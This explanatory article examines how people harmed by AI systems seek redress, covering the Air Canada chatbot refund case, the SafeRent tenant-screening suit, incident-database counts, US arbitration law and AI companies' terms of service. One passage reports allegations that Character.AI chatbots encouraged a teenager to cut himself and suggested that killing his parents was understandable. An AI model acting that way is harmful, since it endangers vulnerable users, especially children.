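# Redress for people harmed by AI systems, and what research on arbitration predicts

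## What happens now when an AI system harms someone?

Redress is any process through which a harmed person can obtain a correction, an explanation or compensation. The main places to seek it after harm by an AI system are a court, a private arbitrator, an ombudsman (an independent body that investigates complaints against organisations, usually free to the complainant) and a compensation fund, which pays people who meet set criteria. The claim may involve the developer, which builds the AI model or system, and the deployer, which uses it on customers, applicants or the public. Sometimes one company is both. The route matters to the injured person, and it also determines what the companies learn about the harm and what it costs them. Many AI companies' terms already specify arbitration for disputes with users, and decades of research on arbitration in employment, banking and securities offer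 some basis for predicting what will happen to AI claims.

### One refund, step by step

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,640.36 in total and applied for the reduction within a week.

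*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, describes what happened next. Moffatt emailed the airline for months without getting a refund. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative conceded that the answer contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then claimed C$880, without a lawyer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. On 14 February 2024, fifteen months after the flights, Rivers ordered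 it to pay C$812.02 within 14 days, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. Air Canada told Ars Technica that it would comply, and the chatbot seemed to be out of service when the outlet's reporter looked for it.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), gave the first three steps from harm to redress their usual names. Naming is recognising that an experience has been injurious. Blaming is attributing the injury to someone's fault and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming is taking the grievance to the party responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party rejects the claim, even by stalling, there is a dispute, and the injured person still has to win and be paid. The litigation scholar Kritzer, building on this work, treats a lawsuit as developing in stages, with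 a barrier to cross at each.

Most people drop out before their experience becomes a dispute, as Felstiner and colleagues stressed. They do not see the experience as an injury, or they blame nobody, or they complain to friends and never to the company. Shipyard workers with asbestosis did not bring claims while they took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Cheaper courts and free legal help assist people who have already reached a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that such reforms could widen inequality, because class and education have already affected who gets that far.

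The early steps were easy for Moffatt. Airline staff explained the real rule, the false answer was on a screen and could be saved, the loss was a known sum, and only one company was visibly involved. These steps were harder for Mary Louis, who applied for a flat in Massachusetts in spring 2021 and, Fortune (2024) reported, received an email in which a "third-party service" turned her down. That service included an algorithm, made by SafeRent Solutions, that scored rental applicants. Louis and a second applicant, Monica Douglas, both Black and both using housing vouchers to pay part of their rent, alleged that the scores put Black and Hispanic applicants at an unlawful disadvantage, according to the US Department of Justice's summary of *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*. A rejected applicant cannot detect such a pattern from one email, because that takes a comparison across many applicants,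 and the company holds the data.

People often do not learn that an algorithm played a part in the decision. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, surveyed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that only 18% require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. They add that many harms are never recorded, because people cannot reach a reporting mechanism or see how the system works.

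Blaming is harder when the developer and deployer are different companies. Moffatt blamed the airline, and the decision doesn't identify who built the chatbot. Louis had applied to a landlord that used another company's software. Lawmakers and judges are still working out how to divide the blame. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers in discrimination cases according to their relative fault. The question doesn't arise when one company is both developer and deployer. On 9 June 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as the technology adviser Heaton (2026) recounts in *You can't blame the AI*. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the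 sources.

### Four routes for the same complaint

Felstiner and colleagues observed that the mechanism a person picks determines which facts are relevant, who takes part, what the process costs, how long it lasts and what remedies are available.

In a court, the injured person files a complaint, the defendant answers, and in the United States each side can demand documents from the other before trial. Hearings and judgments are normally public. One lawsuit can also cover many people with similar claims, as Louis's class action did. SafeRent settled without admitting fault, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 November 2024, about three and a half years after the refusal. The settlement was for $2.275 million, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs. SafeRent also agreed to change the product, as Bloomberg Law reported in *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening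 Tool Suit Approved* (2024). For five years, its reports will leave out the score and any accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, and landlords who ask for a score must certify that the applicant does not currently hold a publicly funded housing voucher. Cohen Milstein says landlords could not adjust the score themselves. If so, suing only the landlord would not have changed the formula.

An arbitration clause is a contract term, agreed before any dispute, that sends disputes to a private decision-maker called an arbitrator. The injured person files a demand with an arbitration organisation, and the two sides usually exchange fewer documents than they would in court. The arbitrator then issues a decision, called an award, that judges will overturn only on narrow grounds. Proceedings are private, and many awards never become public. The same contract often contains a class waiver, in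 which the customer gives up the right to join a class action. Under such terms, Moffatt's complaint would have been a private, individual case. It is less clear whether they would have covered Louis, who applied to a landlord and had no evident agreement with SafeRent.

A person normally complains to the company first and goes to an ombudsman if the answer is unsatisfactory. The ombudsman's staff investigate, ask the company for its records, and recommend or order a remedy, depending on their powers. The complainant needs no lawyer. Because the office receives complaints from many people about the same company, its staff may spot a pattern that nobody could see from a single complaint.

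People can claim from a compensation fund without facing an opponent. The applicant sends evidence of a harm that the fund covers, an administrator checks it against the criteria, and the fund pays from money that companies or the state have contributed. Usually nobody has to prove fault. The American model is the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an administrative alternative to suing over vaccine injuries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that schemes of this type deliver 85% of damages to victims. The estimate doesn't show whether manufacturers take more care.

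### How often a remedy follows

Moffatt and Louis are unusual because both received some redress. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count of what follows an AI harm. It covers 1,060 incidents, all submitted before December 2024, from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. The researchers used 200 of these to build a list of ten kinds of response, then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, mark which ones appeared in each incident's summary and linked news articles.

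| Response recorded | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action begun | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation to those harmed | 65 | 6% |
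| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Xiao and colleagues found some form of remedy in 15% of incidents, but they count penalties as remedies. Fines generally go to a regulator, so the compensation row is the relevant one for an injured person.

The 6% is a share of incidents, so a $2.5 million class settlement by the delivery company DoorDash counts once, as does an error that cost one traveller a few hundred dollars. It is therefore not a claim rate (the share of people with a legal grievance who file a formal claim), which researchers have measured in other fields. The incidents also come mostly from the press, which favours conspicuous cases and rarely hears of private payments. Social media companies, for example, have been settling suits over teenagers' mental health, often on confidential terms, with more than 9,000 cases pending, according to International Business Times'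 *Social Media Companies Continue To Settle Lawsuits For Millions* (2026). The repository could record such a settlement as a lawsuit with no compensation. Many of the 176 legal actions were also unresolved when the researchers looked.

The language model also made labeling errors. Xiao and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 200 test cases, 20 for each kind of response, and the two agreed 87% of the time. On compensation, the model was right in only 16 of 20 cases. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many of these errors were missed payments and how many were payments the model wrongly found, so the true number could be above or below 65. Despite these limitations, the data support the modest finding that recorded payments to the people harmed are rare, even when an AI harm gets into the news.

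Evidence from a second database also suggests that companies are often unwilling to explain themselves. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one. This figure is lower than the 51% above mostly because Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement, including denials, while the database's editors look for a direct acknowledgement of the incident.

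### What comes back to the company

A redress process can produce two kinds of feedback. Information feedback is what a developer, its rivals, regulators and the public learn about a harm and its cause. Incentive feedback is the financial or reputational loss that the process imposes on the party able to prevent the harm. Either can occur without the other. In a confidential settlement, the company pays, but its rivals and regulators learn little. A complaints log that nobody acts on can provide information but gives the company no incentive to prevent the harm.

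Aviation is the usual model for information feedback. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialist teams to investigate accidents and publishes detailed findings for the whole industry to use. The founders of the AI Incident Database had this model in mind, but they had no investigators, and press reports seldom contain the technical detail a developer would need. Richards and colleagues point to one exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators published investigation reports on it, and a later researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the public record.

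Moffatt's case produced good information about the harm but almost none about its cause. Air Canada learned of the false answer from an email and a screenshot a year before it lost the case, and other companies with chatbots could read the published decision. But Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers did not need to ask, because the airline was responsible for its website regardless of how the error arose.

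Incentive feedback lends itself to arithmetic. For a company deciding how much care to take, what counts is the average cost of a harm across all the people harmed, including those who never complain:

**Expected cost per harm = (chance of noticing × chance of claiming × chance of success × payment) + legal and reputational cost**

Each chance applies only to people who got through the step before, and the last term is an average over every harm. Suppose an AI system costs 1,000 people $1,000 each. If half of them notice, a tenth of those claim, and half of the claims succeed, then 50 people claim and the company pays 25 of them $1,000 each, which comes to $25 per harm. If each claim also costs the company $500 in lawyers' time and bad publicity, that adds another $25 per harm, so its expected cost for a $1,000 harm is $50. A company that looked only at this figure would pay for a fix costing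 $20 per harm avoided and refuse one costing $200, although the second would save people five times its price.

Doubling the payment to $2,000 raises the expected cost from $50 to $75. Doubling the chance of a claim instead raises it to $100, because every extra claim brings its own legal cost whether or not it succeeds. The effect of arbitration on the number of claims therefore deserves as much attention as its effect on who wins.

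The formula multiplies averages, which can understate what a company will pay, because people with large losses are more likely to claim than people with small ones. It also assumes that the company can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on AI tools that give legal help, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a firm will disregard any liability beyond its assets, and many AI start-ups have few assets. Finally, the formula gives the cost to whichever company pays, which may not be the one that could have prevented the harm. Air Canada paid the C$812.02. If another firm built the chatbot, that firm would have lost money only through its contract with the airline or by losing the airline's business.

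## Who is bound by the arbitration clause in an AI company's terms?

Air Canada relied on its contract terms against Jake Moffatt but never produced them. A company that produces terms with an arbitration clause, and shows that the customer accepted them, may be able to move a complaint out of court before a judge considers the harm. In the United States, its lawyers do this by filing a motion to compel arbitration. The outcome depends on a 1925 federal statute, state contract law and, quite often, the layout of a sign-up screen.

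### The Federal Arbitration Act and *Concepcion*

Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 because American judges were refusing to enforce agreements to arbitrate future disputes. Section 2 of the Act makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as fraud or duress. In *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*, law professor Horton (2025) reports that most experts think Congress wanted only a procedural rule for federal courts, suited to factual disputes between merchants.

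Starting in the 1980s, the Supreme Court read the Act far more broadly. It held in 1984 that the Act applies in state courts and overrides state law, in 1985 that it covers antitrust claims, and in 2001 that it reaches most employment contracts. The Court reasoned that a person who agrees to arbitrate keeps every legal right and changes only the forum. Businesses responded by putting arbitration clauses in the fine print of their contracts with customers and workers.

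Judges still had one check on these clauses, the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract term. When companies began adding class waivers, most judges used the doctrine to reject the waivers in cases where a company had taken a small amount from each of many people. They reasoned that nobody would sue over such sums without a class action, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

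*AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) concerned almost exactly that amount. Vincent and Liza Concepcion objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. AT&T's contract ruled out class actions but promised a reward to any customer who won more in arbitration than AT&T had offered as a settlement. In the version Horton describes, the reward was $10,000, plus the cost of expert witnesses and double the lawyers' fees. Lower courts still refused to enforce such waivers because few people would bother to pursue the reward. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Courts can no longer strike down a class waiver in an arbitration agreement as unconscionable, so a company can use one clause to make customers arbitrate their disputes individually.

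In 2022, Congress made an exception for people who allege sexual assault or sexual harassment, letting them choose court despite an arbitration clause. Claims that a chatbot sexually groomed a child might qualify, though Congress was presumably thinking of human harassers.

### What the judge decides

*Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, gives a standard statement of the test for sending a dispute to arbitration, in a case involving the online gaming platform Roblox. The judge asks whether the two parties agreed to arbitrate and, if they did, whether the agreement covers their dispute. The company has to show that both are more likely than not. If the other side denies having agreed, the judge gives that side the benefit of reasonable doubts. If the answer to both questions is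 yes, the judge must send the case to arbitration.

State contract law governs whether there was an agreement, which online usually depends on notice and assent. Notice means the page displayed the terms, or a link to them, conspicuously enough for a reasonable person to see. Assent means the user did something that unambiguously signalled acceptance. Courts routinely enforce "clickwrap", where the user must tick a box or tap a button to accept the terms. They are much more sceptical of "browsewrap", where a company puts a link in the page footer and treats any use of the site as consent. A "sign-in wrap" falls between the two, with a line of text near the sign-up button telling users that they accept the linked terms by signing up.

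The claims an arbitration clause covers depend on its wording. Many clauses cover any claim "arising out of or relating to" the contract or the service. Others cover any future dispute with the company, on any subject, and Horton found that 36% of the clauses in his study were "infinite" in this way.

The parties can also agree to a delegation clause, which has an arbitrator settle most of these questions. The Supreme Court has upheld such clauses. The judge then decides little more than whether the parties formed an agreement, and the arbitrator decides whether the arbitration clause is fair and whether the dispute belongs in arbitration.

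Sheri Shelton, who delivered groceries through Walmart's Spark programme, sued Walmart for $17.8 million on behalf of herself and 14,506 other drivers, alleging that it had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. Walmart produced a contract that combined an arbitration clause, a class waiver and a delegation clause. Six months after Shelton filed, the judge sent the dispute to a private tribunal. Horton writes that it presumably went there as an individual claim.

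### How common the clauses are

Horton collected 582 arbitration clauses that Fortune 500 companies had imposed on consumers or workers, mostly from trial court filings. By his count, 63% of the companies require at least some customers to arbitrate, 53% require at least some non-union workers to do so, and 79% do at least one of these. Of the clauses, 77% expressly bar class actions and 78% contain a delegation clause. About half include a term that some judges would find unconscionable.

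The 63% is a share of companies, and the share of transactions is probably lower. Horton counted Hewlett Packard because it requires arbitration for a sweepstakes, although its sales and warranty terms have no such clause and a buyer with a faulty laptop can sue. He estimates that a fifth of the consumer contracts cover only a narrow dealing like this. More than a third of the clauses date from before 2018, so some companies will have changed their terms since. The industry figures are a better guide for ordinary customers. Every Fortune 500 company in media, in food and drug retail, and in hotels and restaurants had a consumer arbitration clause, and no aerospace or defence company did.

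### The AI companies' own terms

Not all AI developers follow this pattern. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers in the United States and most other countries, contain an arbitration clause. Consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate contract, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have no arbitration clause. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, dropped arbitration for a time in favour of Texas courts, as its *Terms of Service* (2026) show.

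| Consumer terms | Where a dispute goes | Opt-out from arbitration | Class waiver | Cap on what the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Private arbitration or small claims court | Within 30 days | Yes | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Courts in San Francisco | No arbitration clause | No | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
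| xAI, April 2026 | Courts in two Texas counties or the federal court for northern Texas | No arbitration clause | Yes | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, Europe | The consumer's local courts | No arbitration clause | No | None for private use |

OpenAI's clause covers even claims that arose before the terms existed. Users can opt out by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account or of any change to the arbitration terms. Someone who opts out only of a change is still bound by the previous version. A person with a complaint must first notify OpenAI and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. Either side can then take the dispute to National Arbitration and Mediation, a private provider. One arbitrator, either a retired judge or a California lawyer, hears it by video if possible. Separate rules apply when 25 or more similar claims arrive together.

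The company, which now trades as SpaceXSI, has since replaced the Texas terms. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 27 October. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, a version from earlier that month kept the Texas courts and added arbitration as a fallback if a judge refuses to enforce the choice of Texas. ConductAtlas also lists the class waiver as new, although the April terms already had one, so its summary is not fully reliable.

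The April combination of a court clause with a class waiver is legally weaker than an arbitration clause with a class waiver. *Concepcion* protects class waivers in arbitration agreements because the Federal Arbitration Act covers those agreements. A waiver outside an arbitration agreement is subject to ordinary state contract law, including the doctrine of unconscionability.

The companies' liability caps are similar and very low. A person who pays $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, and a user of the free version $100, whatever the harm. All three US contracts apply the cap only as far as the law allows, and a judge might well refuse to apply it to a serious injury, but a judge may never get to decide. Horton explains that courts treat an arbitration clause as a separate contract from the rest of the terms, and most will not consider unfair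 terms elsewhere in the contract when deciding whether to enforce the clause. OpenAI's cap is outside its arbitration clause, so in most courts a user couldn't avoid arbitration by attacking the cap, and the arbitrator would decide whether the cap holds. Microsoft's services agreement of July 2024, one of Horton's examples, also places its liability limit outside the arbitration clause and ties it to the customer's fee.

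The class waiver matters most where the law sets a fixed sum per violation. On 5 May 2026 a user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. *Are your terms of use enforceable*, a commentary on the suit by the law firm FKKS, reports potential damages of $5,000 per violation for a class that the plaintiff estimates in the millions. Under OpenAI's terms, each class member would have to claim separately.

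### Consumers in the EU and the UK

OpenAI has no arbitration clause for European consumers, and EU law gives it little reason to write one. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 lists terms that courts may regard as unfair, including those that force a consumer to take disputes exclusively to arbitration outside the ordinary legal framework. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract stands. Under a 2013 directive on out-of-court dispute resolution, a consumer who agrees to such a process before a dispute arises keeps the right to go to court.

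The UK kept the 1993 rules in its Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under its Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer claiming £5,000 or less, which would cover nearly every refund dispute like Moffatt's. The 2015 Act also prevents a business from limiting its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, so a $100 cap would be unenforceable in the UK in the kind of case where American families are contesting one.

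OpenAI's European terms follow these rules. Consumers can sue in their local courts under the law of the country where they live, and the $100 cap applies only to business use. xAI's April terms also let European consumers sue at home. The same chatbot error could therefore lead to a public court judgment if the user lives in Dublin, but a private arbitration award if the user lives in Denver.

### A notice at the bottom of the screen

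*Rose v. X.AI* tested whether a user of an AI chatbot had notice of its terms and agreed to them. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account on 11 March 2025, when xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) of 14 February were in force. In July Rose paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. Rose says that xAI charged another $30 in each of the next three months, that it was not clear the subscription would renew, and that cancelling was too difficult. In June 2026 Rose sued on behalf of all US subscribers in the same position.

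By then xAI's terms sent disputes to Texas courts, but its lawyers relied on the version in force when Rose signed up, which contained an arbitration clause with a 30-day opt-out. On 22 October 2026 Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court in northern California, refused to compel arbitration. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) describes the reasoning. The screen offered four ways to sign up, with the notice of terms well below them at the bottom. Rose picked the second, "Sign up with email", and then had no reason to read further. xAI also did not ask users to tick a box or tap a button to accept the terms. xAI argued that the page was uncluttered and that a reasonable person would see the whole column. Wise replied that in the cases xAI cited, users had also had to accept the terms explicitly.

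Wise adopted the analysis in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided in the same district on 13 August. In that case, another judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens presented the terms too inconspicuously to require a user to sue in Texas courts, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

The two rulings help people who joined through that screen, and perhaps users of other services with similar screens. They are of little use to anyone who joins after a redesign, because a company can fix the defect with one tick-box and leave the arbitration clause unchanged. Wise's ruling does not cover whether arbitration is a fair way to settle a dispute over $90.

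### Children and their parents

A minor can usually cancel a contract, but an AI company may still be able to send a child's claim to arbitration if its terms include a delegation clause. Such a clause can leave the arbitrator to decide whether the contract is enforceable. Hollingsworth, Sacks and Halkias (2026) discuss these clauses in *Products liability claims against digital platforms ignore agreements to arbitrate*, from the point of view of lawyers who defend such cases. They argue that being under age affects whether a contract is enforceable, not whether the parties formed one, so the arbitrator, not the judge, decides whether the child can cancel. They cite *Tomlin v. Roblox*, in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania enforced an arbitration clause in May 2026 against children who played on accounts their parents had set up.

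Two Texas families faced this argument after they sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in December 2024 over harm to a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app on which users talk to AI-generated characters. The complaint alleges that the app's chatbots encouraged the boy to cut himself and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In March 2025 Google and the founders asked the court to send the case to arbitration under Character.AI's terms of service. *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025), a summary by the legal news service MLex, reports that they also sought to bind the parents, who had never signed the terms.

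The families replied that the clause was "buried" and could not be enforced against children. But according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025), they also told the court that the defendants' strategy had left them no practical choice except to let an arbitrator decide that point.

The boy's mother, who had sued anonymously, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. In her written statement, *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), she writes that Character.AI relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She writes that the company made clear the family would be stuck in appeals for years if they refused to arbitrate. Such a warning is credible because a company that loses a motion to compel arbitration in federal court can appeal at once, and since the Supreme Court decided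 *Coinbase v. Bielski* in 2023, the trial judge must pause the case during the appeal. The family filed for arbitration to have the contract declared void, but by her account Character.AI then refused to take part. She also objects that the company questioned her son under oath while he was in a mental health institution, against his doctors' advice.

This is one party's account of a lawsuit that was still pending. The testimony describes a $100 cap in a contract, not an offer of $100 or a ruling that the family could recover no more than that. Her account is more informative about timing. Nine months after filing, the family was still disputing where the case should be heard.

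Roblox failed to move a California father's proposed class action to arbitration. Damien Uhl had let his 12-year-old daughter open an account with his email address, and the account was used to make more than 160 purchases of Robux, the platform's currency. Roblox told buyers on its purchase screens that they were accepting its terms, so it argued that Uhl had agreed to arbitrate each time he bought Robux or authorised his daughter to. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found that Roblox had not proved that Uhl, rather than his daughter, made the purchases, or that she had acted as his agent.

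The decisions in California and Pennsylvania conflict less than they appear to, because a parent who sets up the account has probably accepted some terms, while a parent whose child sets it up may not have accepted any. AI companies' age rules differ in whether a parent must accept the terms. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. OpenAI allows users from 13 with a parent's permission but does not ask the parent to accept the terms. xAI's April terms required a teenager's parent to agree to them as well, which would give the company a stronger argument against the parent if it could prove the parent agreed.

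OpenAI's terms also reserve disputes about "enforceability" for judges in San Francisco, though that sentence may refer only to the class waiver. On the broader reading, a judge would decide whether a child could cancel. Bot Mutiny reports that on 13 October 2026 a parent of two children in Hawaii filed a proposed class action claiming that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law.

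### Bereaved relatives and people who never signed up

In 2024 a widower sued Disney after his wife died of an allergic reaction at a restaurant at its Florida resort. Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration because he had once signed up for a free trial of its streaming service, Disney+. Horton cites this as an example of an infinite clause. Disney dropped the request after a public outcry, so no judge ruled on it.

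Relatives more often face a clause that the dead person accepted. Whether it binds them depends on whether state law treats a wrongful-death claim as the family's own. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that the claim derives from the dead person's rights, so a worker's arbitration agreement bound his survivors. Ohio's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *Peters v. Columbus Steel Castings* (2007), because Ohio law gives the family a claim of its own. In some states but not others, the same terms of service could therefore bind families now suing over deaths they attribute to chatbots.

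People who never used the product are in the best position to stay in court. They include rental applicants like Mary Louis, people a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, and pedestrians hit by self-driving cars. An arbitration clause can bind them only through a rule of state law, such as the rules on agents or on people who claim a contract's benefits while rejecting its obligations.

Companies also use the same rules to rely on contracts they did not write. Horton found 69 cases in which a firm tried to use another company's arbitration clause. American Airlines, for example, invoked the terms of the travel site Expedia against passengers who had booked there. Google's motion in Texas also tried to use another company's clause, in this case Character.AI's.

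This matters for AI because people often use a developer's model through another company. A customer who talks to a shop's chatbot has not accepted the consumer terms of the company that built the model, and OpenAI uses separate terms for businesses like the shop. But the customer may have accepted the shop's terms, and if those contain an arbitration clause, the developer may try to invoke it. Whether it succeeds will depend on the clause's wording and the state's law.

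### The defence lawyers' case

Hollingsworth and colleagues think that companies facing injury claims over online platforms should consider a motion to compel arbitration as their first filing. Arbitration protects trade secrets because it is private, and it cuts costs because the parties exchange fewer documents. It also keeps a company out of class actions and multidistrict litigation, the federal procedure that gathers similar lawsuits before one judge. In multidistrict litigation, lawyers prepare only a handful of cases for trial, and Hollingsworth and colleagues argue that plaintiffs' firms can hide weak claims among thousands of others and use the total to extract a settlement. A company that loses the motion loses only what it spent on it. Hollingsworth and colleagues rate the chance of success as relatively high when the user is an adult and the sign-up screen was clear.

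Supporters of arbitration also argue that it helps claimants. The labour law scholar Samuel Estreicher, whom Horton quotes, argued in 2001 that without arbitration employees would have a "cadillac" system for the few and a "rickshaw" system for the many. On this view, courts serve people whose claims are large enough to attract a lawyer, and everyone else is better off with a quick, informal hearing than with a lawsuit they can't afford to bring. This holds only if people with small grievances actually use arbitration. The confidentiality that defendants value also limits what others can learn from disputes.

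Hollingsworth and colleagues concede that arbitration can also work against the company. The company, too, can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, and unless its terms allow similar claims to be combined, it pays for each one separately. Instagram's terms include an arbitration clause, but in the litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, its owner Meta has not tried to enforce the clause against the thousands of people suing over personal injuries. A filing in the case refers to the "massive arbitration fees" that individual hearings would entail, and notes that the plaintiffs have disaffirmed the clause.

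## Does an arbitration clause reduce the number of claims?

Samuel Estreicher defended arbitration by arguing that it gives a hearing to people who can't afford a lawsuit. If that is right, people with arbitration clauses should bring at least as many claims as people without them. American employment is a good place to check, because millions of workers must arbitrate while millions of others, with much the same legal rights, can still sue.

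Nobody knows how many workers with or without arbitration clauses have a legal grievance, so we can't directly calculate what share of them file claims. In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, the labour law scholar Estlund (2018) instead used lawsuits by workers without clauses to estimate how many arbitrations workers with clauses would have filed in 2016 if they had filed claims at the same rate. She then compared that estimate with the number they did file.

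### Counting the missing employment claims

Estlund starts with Alexander Colvin's 2017 estimate that arbitration clauses cover 56% of non-union private-sector workers, or about 60 million people. In 2016, 2,879 people filed claims under such clauses with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the country's largest arbitration provider. Surveys suggested that about half of employers' clauses name the AAA, so Estlund scaled up its caseload to estimate that there were about 5,126 arbitrations nationwide.

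Federal courts received about 31,000 employment suits that year. If the 44% of workers without arbitration clauses filed all of them, the other 56% should have brought 56/44 times as many claims, or just over 39,000. Estlund made two corrections. Government workers, about 15% of employees, seldom have arbitration clauses, so she removed their likely share of the suits, which left 26,300. She also allowed for the possibility that some of the remaining plaintiffs had a clause and sued anyway. If none did, the expected number of arbitrations is 26,300 × 56/44, or about 33,500. If workers with clauses sued as often as everyone else, it is 56% of 26,300, or about 14,700. Subtracting the 5,126 actual arbitrations leaves between 9,600 and 28,400 missing claims.

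This leaves out state courts, where employees file most of their suits. Estlund took a figure of 195,000 a year from the researcher Mark Gough. She then added group suits under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Workers filed 8,686 suits under the Act in 2016, and Estlund assumed that 7,000 of them were group suits averaging 50 workers each, which adds 350,000 people.

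| Court claims counted | Number | Expected arbitrations | Share filed, if workers filed 5,126 | Share filed, if workers filed 5,758 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal suits | 26,300 | 14,700–33,500 | 15–35% | 17–39% |
| Federal and state suits | 221,300 | 124,000–282,000 | 1.8–4.1% | 2.0–4.6% |
| Federal and state suits, plus members of group suits | 571,300 | 320,000–727,000 | 0.7–1.6% | 0.8–1.8% |

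Estlund concludes from the bottom row that workers file well under 2% of the arbitrations one would expect. The middle row follows from her figures but does not appear in her article.

The last column corrects a small error by replacing Estlund's 5,126 with 5,758, which is twice 2,879. Her figure is twice 2,563, the AAA's yearly average for 2012 to 2016, which she gives in a footnote. The correction lowers the number of missing claims in the top row to between 8,900 and 27,700 and leaves the bottom row under 2%, so it doesn't affect her argument.

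The choice of which court claims to count matters far more. Group members make up 61% of the bottom row, and their number depends on an assumed average of 50 per suit. Estlund considers this conservative, and another scholar has used 500. Martin Malin, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, objects to counting group members at all because they took no initiative beyond answering a notice inviting them to join a suit. That is a good reason to use the middle row to measure whether a clause discourages individuals. But a company has to answer group members' claims too, so the bottom row is closer to the number of claims it avoids when its clause also contains a class waiver. According to The Regulatory Review, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that employers may insist on individual arbitration.

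### Testing the assumptions

Doubling the AAA's caseload to account for other providers is a guess, because those providers publish little. Estlund suspects that the result is too high and that the real total may be 4,000 or less, because employers control some of the other providers and workers are probably less willing to use those. Even if workers filed 20,000 arbitrations in 2016, far more than the doubled figure, that would be only 7% to 16% of the number expected in the middle row.

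Colvin's 56% was much higher than his earlier estimate of about 20%, which was based on the telecommunications industry. If the earlier estimate were right, the middle row would predict 44,000 to 55,000 arbitrations, and workers would have filed 10% to 13% of that number.

Gough's state figure is the least reliable number in the calculation. He multiplied the 5.9 million civil cases filed in state courts in 2013 by 3.3%, which was employment's share of civil verdicts in 2005. State courts handle huge numbers of debt cases that never go to trial, so employment's share of filings is probably smaller than its share of verdicts. If its share of filings is a third of its share of verdicts, workers filed 5% to 11% of the expected arbitrations. But Gough's figure also excludes California and four other jurisdictions with 18% of the US population, which biases it downward.

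The assumption that workers with and without clauses have equally many grievances is harder to test. Larger employers are more likely to use clauses, and if they also obey the law more carefully, their workers will have fewer claims to bring in any forum. Estlund replies that private hearings may also attract employers with something to hide, and she knows of no data that would settle the question. Workers at large firms also have more federal rights to sue over, because the main federal law against job discrimination does not cover employers with fewer than 15 workers.

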